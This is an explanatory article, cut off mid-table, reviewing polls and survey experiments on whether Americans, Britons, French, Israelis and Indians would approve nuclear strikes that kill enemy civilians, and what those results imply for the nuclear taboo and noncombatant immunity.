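# Public support for nuclear strikes that kill enemy civilians, and what it means for AI built to refuse them

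## What do these surveys test?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Political scientists disagree about why, and about how much ordinary people's moral views have contributed. Since 2013 some of them have tried to measure those views with surveys that describe a crisis and ask respondents whether they would back a nuclear strike, in some cases one that kills 100,000 civilians or more. The answers bear on how free a leader is to order such a strike, and on whether voters would accept an AI system designed to refuse to help with one.

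In this literature, "first use" means using nuclear weapons against an enemy that has not used them in the conflict. "Nuclear retaliation" means using them in response to an enemy's nuclear attack. A nuclear response to a poison gas attack is therefore first use, though people might call it retaliation in everyday speech.

Noncombatant immunity, also called distinction in just war doctrine, is the rule in ethics and the law of war that armed forces may not deliberately attack civilians. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who has run many of the surveys discussed here, described it as one of the principles of that doctrine in an interview with the Carnegie Council (2017). Bombing a residential district to kill its residents breaks the rule, but an attack on a military target that also kills civilians does not necessarily break it. The law also forbids indiscriminate attacks, which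 strike soldiers and civilians alike because they are not directed at a specific military target or cannot be limited to one. An example is attacking a barracks in the middle of a city with a weapon large enough to burn down the city.

### Taboo or tradition

The usual explanation for the long absence of nuclear war is deterrence, meaning that leaders hold back because they fear nuclear retaliation. Tannenwald (2007), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, pointed to cases that deterrence does not explain. The United States did not use the bomb again during roughly the first ten years of the nuclear age, when it had a monopoly and then an overwhelming lead. It later fought North Vietnam and Iraq without using nuclear weapons, though neither could retaliate with them. Britain did not use them against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union did not use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan. American leaders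 also did not use a small nuclear weapon in the Iraqi desert in 1991, where it might have been militarily useful without killing many civilians.

Nina Tannenwald's answer is the nuclear taboo: a moral prohibition on using nuclear weapons, strong enough to make their use almost unthinkable. In her earlier article, Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defined it as "a de facto prohibition against the first use of nuclear weapons", and stressed that the taboo is the belief about the behaviour and not the record of non-use itself. Retaliation falls outside it. So does ownership, which makes it an odd taboo, as she concedes: the Hindu taboo on eating beef does not come with a stockpile of beef and plans for dinner. Nor was it a legal ban. The World Court's advisory opinion of 1996 held that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but the judges could not settle the case of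 a state defending its own survival. (A treaty banning the weapons has been in force since 2021, but it binds only the states that joined, and no nuclear-armed state has.)

In Tannenwald's account, the intuition that killing noncombatants is wrong is at the core of the nuclear taboo. But the taboo and noncombatant immunity are separate prohibitions. A nuclear strike on a warship far out at sea would break the taboo without violating noncombatant immunity, and firebombing a city with conventional weapons would violate only noncombatant immunity. A survey can therefore find that respondents care about one prohibition but not the other.

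In *Taboo or tradition?*, T. V. Paul (2010) argues that "taboo" is too strong a word for the non-use of nuclear weapons. Taboos forbid people even to discuss breaking them, but nuclear states write military strategies that call for nuclear use and have considered it in many crises. Paul describes a more modest tradition of non-use, in which leaders held back because they understood how horrendous the effects of a nuclear attack would be and expected that an attack would damage the reputation of the state responsible. Because that restraint depends on expected consequences, it can weaken when circumstances change them. Tannenwald claims only that no good explanation of non-use can leave out the taboo, so her view is closer to Paul's than their titles suggest. They still disagree about whether people weigh up nuclear use at all.

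That difference makes the dispute testable. Washington Monthly (2011), reporting on an early version of the research, explained that a belief held as a taboo should not shift easily when the advantages and disadvantages of breaking it change. *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth* (Schwartz 2024) illustrates how strict that standard is with incest and cannibalism, which people reject in all circumstances and do not consider. A public could fall well short of that standard and still hold a weaker norm that makes many people reluctant to support a nuclear strike and some of them impossible to persuade.

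### What Americans have said about 1945

Before the experiments, the main evidence about public opinion came from polls on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Gallup asked first, on August 10–15, 1945: "Do you approve or disapprove of using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities?" Eighty-five percent approved. In 1990 Gallup reworded the question. Interviewers reminded people that the United States had dropped the bombs near the end of the war, and asked whether, "looking back", they approved or disapproved "of using the atomic bomb on Japanese cities in 1945". In 2015 and 2025 Pew gave a similar reminder and asked whether using the bomb was "justified" or "not justified".

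The table shows the results, in percentages, from Gallup (2005) and Pew Research Center (2025). The last column, calculated from their figures, is the favourable share among people who took a side.

| Poll | Approve / justified | Disapprove / not justified | No opinion, not sure or no answer | Favourable share of those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, August 1945 | 85 | 10 | 5 | 89 |
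| Gallup, July 1990 | 53 | 41 | 6 | 56 |
| Gallup, November 1991 | 53 | 41 | 6 | 56 |
| Gallup, December 1994 | 55 | 39 | 6 | 59 |
| Gallup, July 1995 | 59 | 35 | 6 | 63 |
| Gallup, July 2005 | 57 | 38 | 5 | 60 |
| Pew, February 2015 | 56 | 34 | 10 | 62 |
| Pew, June 2025 | 35 | 31 | 34 | 53 |

Approval of the bombings has fallen from 85 percent to 35 percent, and scholars have read the drop as a moral revolution. *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (Sagan and Sinclair, 2024) describes how others cite the trend as a sign that the public has gradually absorbed the nuclear taboo. Tannenwald counts public opinion among her evidence for the taboo. Other polling is consistent with that reading. In August 1945, 69 percent of Americans told Gallup that the development of the bomb was a good thing, and in 1998, 61 percent called it a bad thing. Younger people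 are also less likely to approve of the bombings. *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports that 48 percent of people aged 65 and over thought they were justified, against 27 percent of those under 30.

The series is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Nearly all of the reliable fall happened in the 45 years before 1990, a period for which the series has no readings. Approval did not decline between 1990 and 2015. It then dropped by 21 points between 2015 and 2025, but Pew changed the survey in that time. In 2015, interviewers asked the question by telephone and did not offer "not sure" as an answer. In 2025, most respondents filled in an online form that listed "Not sure" as an option, and a third chose it, including 43 percent of women and 22 percent of men. Among people who took a side, the fall is 9 points, to a level a little below that of 1990.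 Some Americans may have changed their minds. Others may have held the same half-formed view all along and called the bombing justified on the telephone because they had to say something. The two polls are not enough to tell these possibilities apart.

Wording matters as much as format. In 2015, 56 percent told Pew that the bombings were justified, but only 46 percent called them "the right thing to do" in a poll that Sagan commissioned that year, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Approval falls further when pollsters offer an alternative. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) gives the results of a question that included a demonstration of the bomb over an unpopulated area. In November 1945, only 13.8 percent chose the demonstration, while 53.5 percent backed the two bombings and another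 22.7 percent wished that Truman had quickly used many more bombs. By 2015, the demonstration had become the most popular answer, at 31.6 percent, against 28.5 percent for the two bombings. The share opposed to any use of the bomb had tripled, but only to 14.4 percent. Respondents who want a demonstration first are looking for a less deadly way to win, and may still accept a nuclear attack. Sagan and Sinclair similarly conclude from a newer survey that most Americans still support the attacks but wish that the government had explored other strategies.

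### Why a question about the past is not enough

Even a perfectly consistent series of polls on Hiroshima would not measure whether people would support such a strike during a war. People who judge the bombing today know how the war ended, and nobody they know is waiting to invade Japan. In 2005, 80 percent told Gallup that the bomb had saved American lives by shortening the war. In the abstract of a 2016 talk at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan complains that such polls never force respondents to face the choice the US government believed it faced, between the bomb and a ground invasion. Respondents can therefore regret the bombing without having to accept an invasion instead.

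Ordinary polls could overstate or understate support for nuclear strikes. In August 1950, with American troops retreating in Korea, 60 percent told Gallup that the United States should not use the atomic bomb there, and 12 percent had no opinion. Five years earlier, 85 percent had approved of using it on Japan. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb by 1950, so fear may explain the reluctance as well as conscience does. In late 2002, before the invasion of Iraq, six in ten Americans in a Washington Post–ABC News poll that Paul cites found a nuclear response acceptable if Saddam Hussein ordered chemical or biological attacks on US troops. The Korea and Iraq questions describe different wars, enemies and provocations. Any of these could account for the gap, and ordinary polling cannot show which.

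### How a survey experiment works

A survey experiment removes that difficulty by holding everything constant except one fact. Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people to read an invented news story in which a hostile state has attacked and the president could destroy its main airfield with a nuclear weapon. A computer randomly assigns 1,000 people to each of two versions. In one, the airfield is in empty desert and the strike would kill no civilians. In the other, it is beside a town and the strike would kill 30,000 residents. Suppose 44 percent of the first group approve of the strike, compared with 29 percent of the second.

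The researchers assigned the stories at random, so the groups should be similar in age, party, temperament and everything else that might affect the answer. With groups of this size, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about four points, so the 15-point difference is the effect of the 30,000 deaths. If the researchers had just asked people why they opposed the strike, they would have learned the reasons people like to give, which may not be their actual reasons.

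The invented numbers also show how survey results can test the theories. If these people held a strict taboo against nuclear weapons, approval would be close to zero in both groups, since both strikes are nuclear. If they believed in noncombatant immunity, approval would collapse in the group whose story includes the town. A 15-point drop suggests that civilian deaths matter to people but that many will accept them. The difference between the groups is also more reliable than the level of approval in either one. The 29 percent depends on details of the story, such as the enemy and the airfield, and a scarier story might have raised approval in both groups without changing the difference.

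Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested the nuclear taboo this way in *Atomic Aversion*. Later researchers have varied other facts. Schwartz, for example, changed which country fired the weapon.

### Preference and approval

The question at the end of the story matters too. Researchers may ask about preference, which is the option a respondent would choose, such as the nuclear strike or a ground assault. They may also ask about approval, which is whether the respondent would back the leader who chose the strike.

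Approval can be higher than preference because people can approve of a strike without ranking it first. Suppose 40 of 100 people prefer the strike and 60 prefer the ground assault. If 20 of those 60 think the decision is close, assume the president knew more than they did, or feel that a country at war should stand behind its leader, they will approve of a strike they would not have ordered, and approval will reach 60 percent. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino 2017) reports a similar result from a 2015 experiment about a war with Iran. In one group, according to Washington Monthly, almost half preferred a nuclear strike and 59 percent would have approved of it.

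A headline that a majority "supports" nuclear use may rest on either approval of a strike or a preference for one. Approval indicates what a leader could get away with. Preference comes closer to what the public would ask for, although even a strong preference puts no pressure on a leader unless voters are ready to punish one who holds back. Tannenwald's theory requires public opposition. In her history of the taboo, citizens and antinuclear movements pressed reluctant governments, which a public can do only if enough people would object to a strike and make their objections felt. Whether leaders listen is a separate question, worth settling only once it is clear whether the public would restrain them, permit them to go ahead, or push them when a nuclear strike looks useful.

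## Would Americans approve a nuclear strike on an enemy city?

In the earliest of these experiments, the target was a laboratory rather than a city. Press and colleagues asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was working on a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria, and that the president could destroy the laboratory with either a nuclear or a conventional strike. In one version, the two strikes were equally likely to succeed. In the others, the nuclear strike was more likely to succeed, by a smaller or a larger margin.

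Respondents were much more willing to use the nuclear weapon when it had a better chance of destroying the target, a difference that would not appear if they held a strict taboo. Press and colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them mainly by their military usefulness.

The people who opposed using the weapon mostly did so because they feared setting a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. That is a worry about consequences, so it fits T. V. Paul's tradition of non-use better than it fits Tannenwald's taboo. It may also be a fragile reason for restraint, because someone who opposes a strike only for fear of the precedent loses that reason once another country has used a nuclear weapon.

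A terrorist bomb laboratory is close to the most favourable case for a nuclear strike. It is also a military target, so respondents could support the attack and still believe in noncombatant immunity, the principle that armed forces may never deliberately kill civilians. The experiment therefore tested the nuclear taboo but barely tested support for that principle.

### A ground war or a bombed city

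In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, the political scientists Sagan and Valentino tested both prohibitions together. In July 2015 the polling firm YouGov showed a representative sample of Americans an invented news story, modelled on the choice between dropping the atomic bomb and invading Japan. The story is summarised in The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017). The United States catches Iran violating the nuclear agreement and imposes severe sanctions. Iran responds by attacking an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 military personnel. The same number of people died at Pearl Harbor, though the story did not mention this. American airstrikes then destroy Iran's nuclear infrastructure, air defences and air force, but the Iranian government refuses to surrender unconditionally. The president orders an invasion. After a few months it has stalled, and 10,000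 American soldiers have died.

At this point the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's senior military advisers, present two options. The army can fight on and take Tehran, but the chiefs expect another 20,000 Americans to die. Or the United States can bomb the city of Mashhad, "deliberately killing civilians", to shock the Iranian government into surrendering.

The words "deliberately killing civilians" prevent respondents from assuming that the bombs were meant for a barracks or a factory and killed civilians by accident. Such an attack violates noncombatant immunity whatever weapon the attacker uses. The story included no reminder of this, but later researchers have tested whether reminders of law and ethics change people's answers. Iran has no nuclear weapons in the story, so respondents did not have to worry about nuclear retaliation.

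Sagan and Valentino varied the weapon and the number of deaths. Some respondents read about a conventional bombing that would kill 100,000 civilians, and others about a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 or 2 million. In another version, the nuclear strike would kill 100,000, but respondents could also choose a peace deal. The table shows the results as percentages, using figures from The National Interest, Preble and Stanford News. The ground war shares are what remains after subtracting the other choices.

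| Strike on Mashhad | Preferred the strike | Preferred something else | Would approve of the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 100,000 civilians killed | 67 | 33 (ground war) | More than for either nuclear strike |
| Nuclear, 100,000 civilians killed | 55.6 | 44.4 (ground war) | Just over 59 |
| Nuclear, 2 million civilians killed | 47.7 | 52.3 (ground war) | Just over 59 |
| Nuclear, 100,000 civilians killed, peace deal available | 40.3 | 41.1 (peace deal), 18.6 (ground war) | – |

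The conventional bombing and the smaller nuclear strike kill the same number of people in the same city for the same purpose, so the 11-point gap between them is the effect of the weapon being nuclear. Americans did show some aversion to nuclear weapons as such. It reduced support for the nuclear strike more than an extra 1.9 million deaths did, which lowered preference by 8 points, but a majority still chose the nuclear strike.

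Respondents showed even less support for noncombatant immunity. Anyone who thought it wrong to kill civilians on purpose should have rejected the conventional bombing too, but only a third of respondents did. Zachary Keck wrote in The National Interest that this was not very surprising. He pointed out that the United States bombed cities in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, and that Americans who turned against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan did so largely because of American deaths, although more Iraqis and Afghans died.

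### What 59 percent approved

The best-known result is that just over 59 percent would have approved of either nuclear strike. Sagan told Washington Monthly that he had expected Americans to value their own troops above foreign civilians, but he was disturbed by how far they would go. Killing 2 million people to save 20,000 soldiers means killing a hundred Iranians for each American saved. In a talk at Harvard, he called it politically very significant that approval did not fall when the death toll rose to 2 million (The Harvard Crimson, 2017).

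But the larger death toll did change which option respondents said they would choose themselves. Most picked the nuclear strike when it would kill 100,000 people, but most rejected it when it would kill 2 million. Approval stayed level because more of the people who rejected the larger strike would still support a president who ordered it.

If everyone who preferred a strike also approved of it, then roughly one in thirteen of those who preferred the ground war in the 100,000 version approved of a strike too (about 3.5 points out of 44.4 percent). In the 2 million version, more than one in five did (over 11 points out of 52.3 percent).

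Sagan and Valentino concluded that most Americans have absorbed neither the nuclear taboo nor a strong norm of noncombatant immunity. Their approval figures support this well, because people who considered a strike on a city unthinkable would be unlikely to approve of one afterwards. The preference figures are more mixed. A majority preferred the nuclear strike in one of the three nuclear versions, where the strike killed 100,000 people and the only alternative was a ground war. They also concluded that public opinion would be unlikely to seriously constrain a president. That conclusion rests mostly on approval, which is the right measure for it.

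Sagan and Valentino also argued that their experiment was a conservative test, because a news story read at home cannot reproduce the urgency and emotion that many Americans felt in 1945. They expected a real war to produce more support for a strike. Anger and fear for the troops could plausibly have this effect. But a real war would also bring things the story left out that might reduce support, such as senior officers publicly opposing the strike or allies threatening to break with the United States over it. The experiment cannot show which of these pressures would be stronger.

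Republicans, older people and those who favoured the death penalty for murderers were more likely to back the nuclear strike. Polls usually find women less willing than men to support the use of force, but here women supported nuclear use at least as much as men did, and in some versions more. Stanford News reported Sagan's explanation that women are more protective of people close to them, which makes them more dovish on most questions about war but more willing to bomb when the choice is between American soldiers and foreign civilians.

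### When respondents could choose a peace deal

In 1945, the United States could have relaxed its demand for unconditional surrender instead of choosing between a ground war and a nuclear strike. After the bombings, Truman signalled that Emperor Hirohito could keep his throne and would not be prosecuted for war crimes. According to Preble, Hirohito later said that without those assurances he would have continued the war, even after two atomic bombs.

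One version of Sagan and Valentino's story included a similar compromise. Ayatollah Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, would give up political power but remain a spiritual leader, with immunity from prosecution for war crimes. When offered this deal, 41.1 percent of respondents chose it, while 40.3 percent still preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians.

Preference for the nuclear strike was 15 points lower than in the version without the deal, a drop almost twice as large as the one caused by raising the death toll from 100,000 to 2 million. Nearly three-quarters of the support for the strike remained. Most of the support for the deal came from people who would otherwise have chosen the ground war, whose share fell by about 26 points, from 44.4 percent to 18.6 percent. They had been unwilling to bomb the city, but were glad to have a way to avoid the invasion as well.

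A wish to save soldiers does not easily explain why some respondents still chose the strike, since the deal would have saved soldiers too. Sagan and Valentino inferred that something besides weighing American lives against Iranian ones influenced the choice, and Preble called it a hunger for vengeance. But the choice alone does not show whether respondents wanted revenge or distrusted the deal. Some may have doubted that Khamenei would give up power, or expected Iran to start another war if he stayed, and so still seen the strike as the surer way to protect American troops.

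The deal also shows that support for a strike depends heavily on which options the public hears about. Truman hid his willingness to accept a conditional surrender, so Americans in August 1945 didn't know it was an alternative to the bomb. A president who wanted to use a nuclear weapon could also present the strike and the invasion as the only options. The 55.6 percent who preferred the strike were given only those two choices.

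On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel, American bases and American allies in the region (Grajewski, 2026, *Israel and the US strike Iran*). Americans who today read the survey's story about a surprise Iranian attack on an aircraft carrier have different memories from the respondents of 2015. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes a later rerun of the scenario in which researchers also varied the number of American soldiers expected to die, giving some respondents no figure and others figures as high as 40,000.

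### A preventive attack on North Korea

Iran started the war in the 2015 story. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *What do Americans really think about conflict with nuclear North Korea?*, Haworth, Sagan and Valentino (2019) reported an experiment on whether Americans would support a preventive attack, in which a state strikes first to destroy weapons that an enemy might use later. YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 3,000 people online in February 2019.

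In the invented news story, North Korea has resumed testing a missile that can carry a nuclear warhead to the continental United States. Officials in Washington are considering a large airstrike to destroy North Korea's nuclear capabilities. The Joint Chiefs make no recommendation, but they warn that a later attack would probably be less effective.

The researchers divided respondents at random into six groups. Three read about a preventive conventional strike that would kill 15,000 North Koreans, 5,000 of them civilians:

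- In the basic version, the strike had a 90 percent chance of success. If it failed, North Korea could retaliate against American troops and South Korea, killing up to 13,500 Americans and 305,000 South Koreans.
- In a more dangerous version, the chance of success was again 90 percent, but North Korea could also retaliate against three American cities and kill another 300,000 people.
- In the least promising version, the three cities were at risk and the strike had only a 50 percent chance of success.

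Two more groups read about a preventive nuclear strike with a 90 percent chance of success. One group read that it would kill 15,000 people, as many as the conventional strike, and the other read that it would kill 1.1 million, including a million civilians. The remaining group read that North Korea had also attacked an American navy ship and killed 46 sailors.

In every preventive version, most people preferred not to strike. Thirty-three percent preferred the nuclear strike that would kill 15,000 North Koreans, and that share did not change significantly when the death toll rose to 1.1 million. Each group had about 500 members on average, so the survey could have missed a modest fall. But it would have detected a collapse in support, which a strong norm against killing civilians should have produced.

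News reports focused on the third of respondents who wanted to attack. UPI (2019) reported that about a third of Americans would support a nuclear strike if North Korea resumed its tests, and The Japan Times (2019) reported that over a third would back a preventive attack, even a nuclear one that they knew would kill a million civilians. 38 North's *A US Preventive Strike Against North Korea* (2019) objected that such headlines obscured the more reassuring result, that most respondents preferred not to start a war.

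The headlines could also understate public support for a strike. Only 33 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike that killed 15,000 people, but 50 percent said they would approve if the president ordered it. Haworth and colleagues attributed the difference to a "rally round the flag" effect, the tendency of people to support their president in an international crisis.

### Who changed their minds, and about what

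Overall preference for the nuclear strike held steady when the death toll rose from 15,000 to 1.1 million, but responses differed by views on the death penalty. Among people who opposed the death penalty, preference for the strike fell from 26 percent to 7 percent, so many of them did care about the million civilians. Among those who favoured the death penalty, it rose from 38 percent to 49 percent. That change is much smaller and could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that more deaths made the strike more attractive to anyone.

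Support for the strike also differed by politics. In the version where the conventional strike had only an even chance of working, 44 percent of President Trump's supporters preferred to attack, compared with 8 percent of everyone else. In all the other versions, most Trump supporters preferred the strike. This suggested to 38 North that partisanship shaped people's views more than informed judgment did. But Trump was president at the time, and the survey cannot separate general support for military force from trust in the president who would order it. The same people might be less willing to strike under a president they disliked.

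Across the whole sample, the chance of success affected support much more than the number of enemy dead did. Forty-one percent of respondents preferred the conventional strike when it had a 90 percent chance of working, and 23 percent when it had a 50 percent chance. As in the Syrian laboratory experiment, people were more willing to attack when they expected the attack to work. Support for the strike rose slightly, if anything, when American cities were at risk, but the change was too small to be reliable. One respondent reasoned that striking carried a 10 percent chance of retaliation, whereas waiting made a future attack certain.

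Waiting would make an attack certain only if North Korea intended to attack regardless of what the United States did. 38 North argued that North Korea's leaders would have every reason not to attack, since they could expect to survive if they never used their nuclear weapons and to be destroyed if they did. The story did not mention this or describe any diplomatic alternative, which made war look harder to avoid than it was. The Iran experiment supports this criticism, because a peace deal there reduced preference for a nuclear strike by 15 percentage points. Still, even without the story making this point, 63 percent of respondents said that the threat of devastating American retaliation could deter Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, from using nuclear weapons.

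Many respondents also overestimated what the American military could do. When the story gave no odds of success, a third thought a conventional strike had at least a 75 percent chance of destroying all of North Korea's nuclear weapons. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, has said that an airstrike could not conceivably do this because nobody knows where all the weapons are. Seventy-four percent of respondents thought American missile defences were likely to be able to shoot down all of three incoming North Korean missiles, but Haworth and colleagues say experts do not share that confidence.

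People who thought the strike very likely to eliminate North Korea's ability to retaliate were three times as likely to prefer it. That comparison alone does not prove that overconfidence creates support for war, because people who already want to attack may convince themselves that it would work. But the researchers also assigned the odds of success at random, and support fell by 18 points when the odds were worse. False confidence probably makes some people more hawkish, and a president who exaggerated the chance of success could expect to gain some support.

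### Why one survey found a majority and the other a third

Part of the difference arises because the usual headline figures measure different things. The Iran figure is the 59 percent who approved of a nuclear strike, while the North Korea figure is the 33 percent who preferred one. The table compares approval with approval and preference with preference, using the smaller nuclear strike from each survey.

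| | Iran, 100,000 civilians killed | North Korea, 15,000 people killed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the nuclear strike | 55.6 | 33 | about 23 points |
| Would approve of it | just over 59 | 50 | about 9 points |

Far fewer Americans wanted to attack North Korea than Iran, but almost as many would have approved of an attack if one were ordered. The main difference left to explain is why so many more people wanted to bomb Iran.

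Dislike of the enemy cannot explain much of the difference between the Iran and North Korea results, because Americans viewed the two countries about equally unfavourably. Pew found that 76 percent had an unfavourable view of Iran in 2015 (cited in Washington Monthly) and 78 percent had an unfavourable view of North Korea in 2017 (cited by Preble).

A better explanation is that Iran attacked first. Preble suggested in 2017, before the North Korea survey, that Americans might support massive retaliation for an attack that had killed Americans and still be unwilling to start a war themselves. The survey's version in which North Korea attacks a navy ship supports him. In that version, 52 percent preferred a massive conventional strike and 59 percent approved of one, even though respondents were reminded that North Korea could retaliate against the United States and South Korea. The deaths of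 46 sailors, far fewer than the 2,403 in the Iran story, were enough to turn a minority in favour of attacking into a majority. Asked about a North Korean invasion of South Korea, 69 percent favoured a conventional response. These results show that an enemy attack makes people more willing to use force, but they only suggest that it makes people more willing to use nuclear weapons, because none of the questions offered a nuclear strike.

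The alternative to a nuclear strike also differed between the two stories. Respondents who rejected the strike on Iran were choosing a ground war in which 20,000 American soldiers would die, while those who rejected it in the North Korea story were leaving things as they were, when no Americans had died and perhaps none would. When Sagan and Valentino gave respondents another way to end the war with Iran, preference for the nuclear strike dropped to 40 percent, much closer to the 33 percent who wanted to use nuclear weapons against North Korea.

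Unlike Iran, North Korea could also retaliate with nuclear weapons, but fear of retaliation does not seem to explain why people held back. Adding 300,000 possible American deaths to the story did not reduce support for attacking. Respondents became more cautious only when the strike's chance of success dropped to 50 percent.

The two surveys differ in all these ways, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference matters. The experiments do show majority support for a nuclear strike on a city in a particular situation, where the enemy had already killed Americans, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and would otherwise have to be defeated in an invasion that would kill many American troops.

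## Do other publics answer the same way?

All the respondents in the Iran and North Korea surveys were Americans, who might be unusual. Their country is the only one to have used nuclear weapons in war, and they have been more willing than Europeans to use force. The political scientists Pierangelo Isernia and Philip Everts compared surveys from several countries about the 2003 Iraq war and found what they called a transatlantic gap (summarised in Battistelli and Farruggia, 2025, *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo*). Europeans held much the same values as Americans but preferred softer tools, and accepted military force only after everything else had failed. Some scholars therefore expected other Western publics to be more averse to using nuclear weapons and killing civilians.

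### Four democracies and a chemical weapons laboratory

In *Kettles of Hawks*, Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) tested that expectation by running the same experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. All four countries have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not officially admit it. Respondents read an invented newspaper article in which a terrorist group in Libya was preparing a chemical attack on Washington, London, Paris or Tel Aviv, depending on where they lived.

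In the version that Battistelli and Farruggia describe, the government could bomb the group's laboratory with conventional weapons, which had a 45 percent chance of destroying it, or with nuclear weapons, which had a 90 percent chance. Either strike would kill 2,700 people. The terrorist attack would kill an estimated 3,000 if it went ahead. The researchers also varied how well the weapons worked and how many civilians would die.

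When the nuclear weapon was more effective than the conventional one, a majority or near-majority in each country was willing to use it. Support was highest among Israelis and lowest among Britons, at close to half, while the French and the Americans were about level. Israelis were also more willing than Americans to target civilians deliberately, and Britons were again the least willing. Despite these differences, Dill and colleagues concluded that American attitudes are not exceptional.

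Support fell in all four countries when the strike would kill more bystanders. Dill and colleagues call this consequentialist reasoning, meaning people judged the strike by its results and not by a fixed rule. The finding counts against a strict nuclear taboo but is weaker evidence about noncombatant immunity, because the bystanders in this story die as a side effect of an attack on a laboratory. The law of war permits such deaths if they are not excessive relative to the military gain, so a person who respected the law could support the strike at 2,700 deaths and oppose it at a much higher number.

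In this story, the nuclear strike has a much lower expected death toll than the conventional raid. If the terrorists attack whenever their laboratory survives, the conventional raid leads to an expected 4,350 deaths (2,700 in the bombing, plus a 55 percent chance of an attack that kills 3,000). The nuclear strike leads to 3,000 (2,700 in the bombing, plus a 10 percent chance of the same attack). A respondent who valued every life equally, regardless of nationality, would therefore have reason to choose the nuclear weapon over the conventional one. That choice shows a willingness to use nuclear weapons, but it doesn't show indifference to foreign civilians. Leaving the laboratory alone would also lead to 3,000 deaths, so such a respondent would have no reason to prefer either strike to doing nothing.

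### Polls that ask without a story

Benoît Pelopidas and Kjølv Egeland objected in 2023 that these findings clash with existing polls in France, Britain and the United States, which show relatively strong opposition to nuclear use. Horschig's *Israel and the Nuclear Norm* reports that 85 percent of Central and Eastern Europeans polled in March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, said no situation would morally justify using nuclear weapons.

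Battistelli and Farruggia surveyed 802 Italians online in January 2025. Eighty-one percent agreed that nuclear weapons are fundamentally different from conventional ones and that using them is always wrong. Ten percent saw them as merely more powerful and thought using them was appropriate in certain cases. The other 9 percent did not know or did not answer.

Battistelli and Farruggia argue that these percentages differ so sharply from the near-majorities for a nuclear strike because the two kinds of survey measure different things. An ordinary poll records opinions, which are detached judgements about nuclear weapons in general. An experiment with a vivid story records attitudes, which are more emotional and closer to how people might react in a crisis. On this view, the same Italian could sincerely call nuclear use always wrong and still back a strike on a laboratory that threatened Rome.

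That may be true, but their survey cannot show it, because they gave the Italians no story to react to. A simpler explanation, which they consider secondary, is that nuclear use is easy to reject when a general question mentions no benefit from it, whereas in the Libya story the nuclear weapon doubles the chance of stopping a massacre. Each answer to the Italian question also combined two judgements. Someone who thought nuclear weapons fundamentally different but justified as a last resort had no answer that fit, and may have settled for "always wrong" as the closer of the two. Asking the same people both a general question and a scenario question would show how many change their answer.

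Battistelli and Farruggia also worry that the invented articles push respondents towards a strike. In the headline of the American version of the Libya story, the Joint Chiefs said a nuclear strike would double the chances of destroying the laboratory. Dill and colleagues have answered, as Sagan and Valentino did about the Iran story, that respondents may feel too little emotion rather than too much. But this does not address the worry about the headline, because even a calm respondent might defer to the generals, and in a real crisis the generals might disagree with one another or advise against the strike.

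### Strikes by an ally or an enemy

Each of these experiments asked people about a strike by their own government. Schwartz pointed out that people might support such a strike and still condemn one by any other country. American officials long assumed that foreigners would condemn an American one. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that using nuclear weapons over Berlin "would surely cost us our allies". Tannenwald also considers world opinion one of three ways the taboo restrains leaders, along with their own consciences and public opinion at home.

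Schwartz ran four experiments with online samples in 2021, three in the United States and one in India. He reused the stories about a terrorist laboratory and the war with Iran, but randomly varied which country used the nuclear weapon.

In June, about 800 Americans read that a nuclear strike had destroyed an underground laboratory where the Islamic State was building an atomic bomb, and had unintentionally killed 1,000 civilians and injured 1,200 people. Approval was 53.8 percent when the attacker was the United States, 54.3 percent when it was France, about 44 percent when it was Pakistan and about 40 percent when it was Russia.

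The July experiment gave about 900 Americans the Iran story, in the version where a nuclear strike would kill 100,000 civilians. Of those who read about an American strike, 53.7 percent would have approved of it, compared with 48.9 percent of those who read about an Israeli one. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. Schwartz also varied whether the leader was a man or a woman, and found clearer differences between the two countries when both leaders were women.

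Only about 43 percent called the strike on the Iranian city ethical, so roughly one in ten respondents would have approved of an American strike without considering it ethical. Preference was again lower than approval, with 40 percent preferring the American strike to continuing the ground war. Schwartz then added the option of withdrawing all the soldiers before Iran surrendered, which the 2015 experiment had not included. About a third still preferred the nuclear strike, and the rest preferred to withdraw.

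In 2015, 55.6 percent preferred the strike to the ground war. Schwartz suggests that the norm against nuclear use may have grown somewhat stronger since then. The change is large, but he recruited his respondents through a different survey company, and two surveys from different panels are weak evidence of a trend.

In the September experiment, more than 650 Indians responded to the laboratory story. Almost equal shares approved of an Indian strike (55.7 percent) and an American one (54.5 percent), although India and the United States have no defence pact. About 37 percent approved of a strike by Pakistan, India's long-standing enemy. The sample matched the Indian population on age and came fairly close on party support, but it was drawn online and so excluded the many Indians who are offline, which makes the approval levels less certain than in the American experiments.

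In December, Schwartz surveyed Americans again to test whether the lower approval for Russia had anything to do with nuclear weapons. More than 900 participants read about a strike on the laboratory by either the United States or Russia, with either nuclear or conventional weapons.

| | American strike | Russian strike | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 62.9 | about 47 | 16 |
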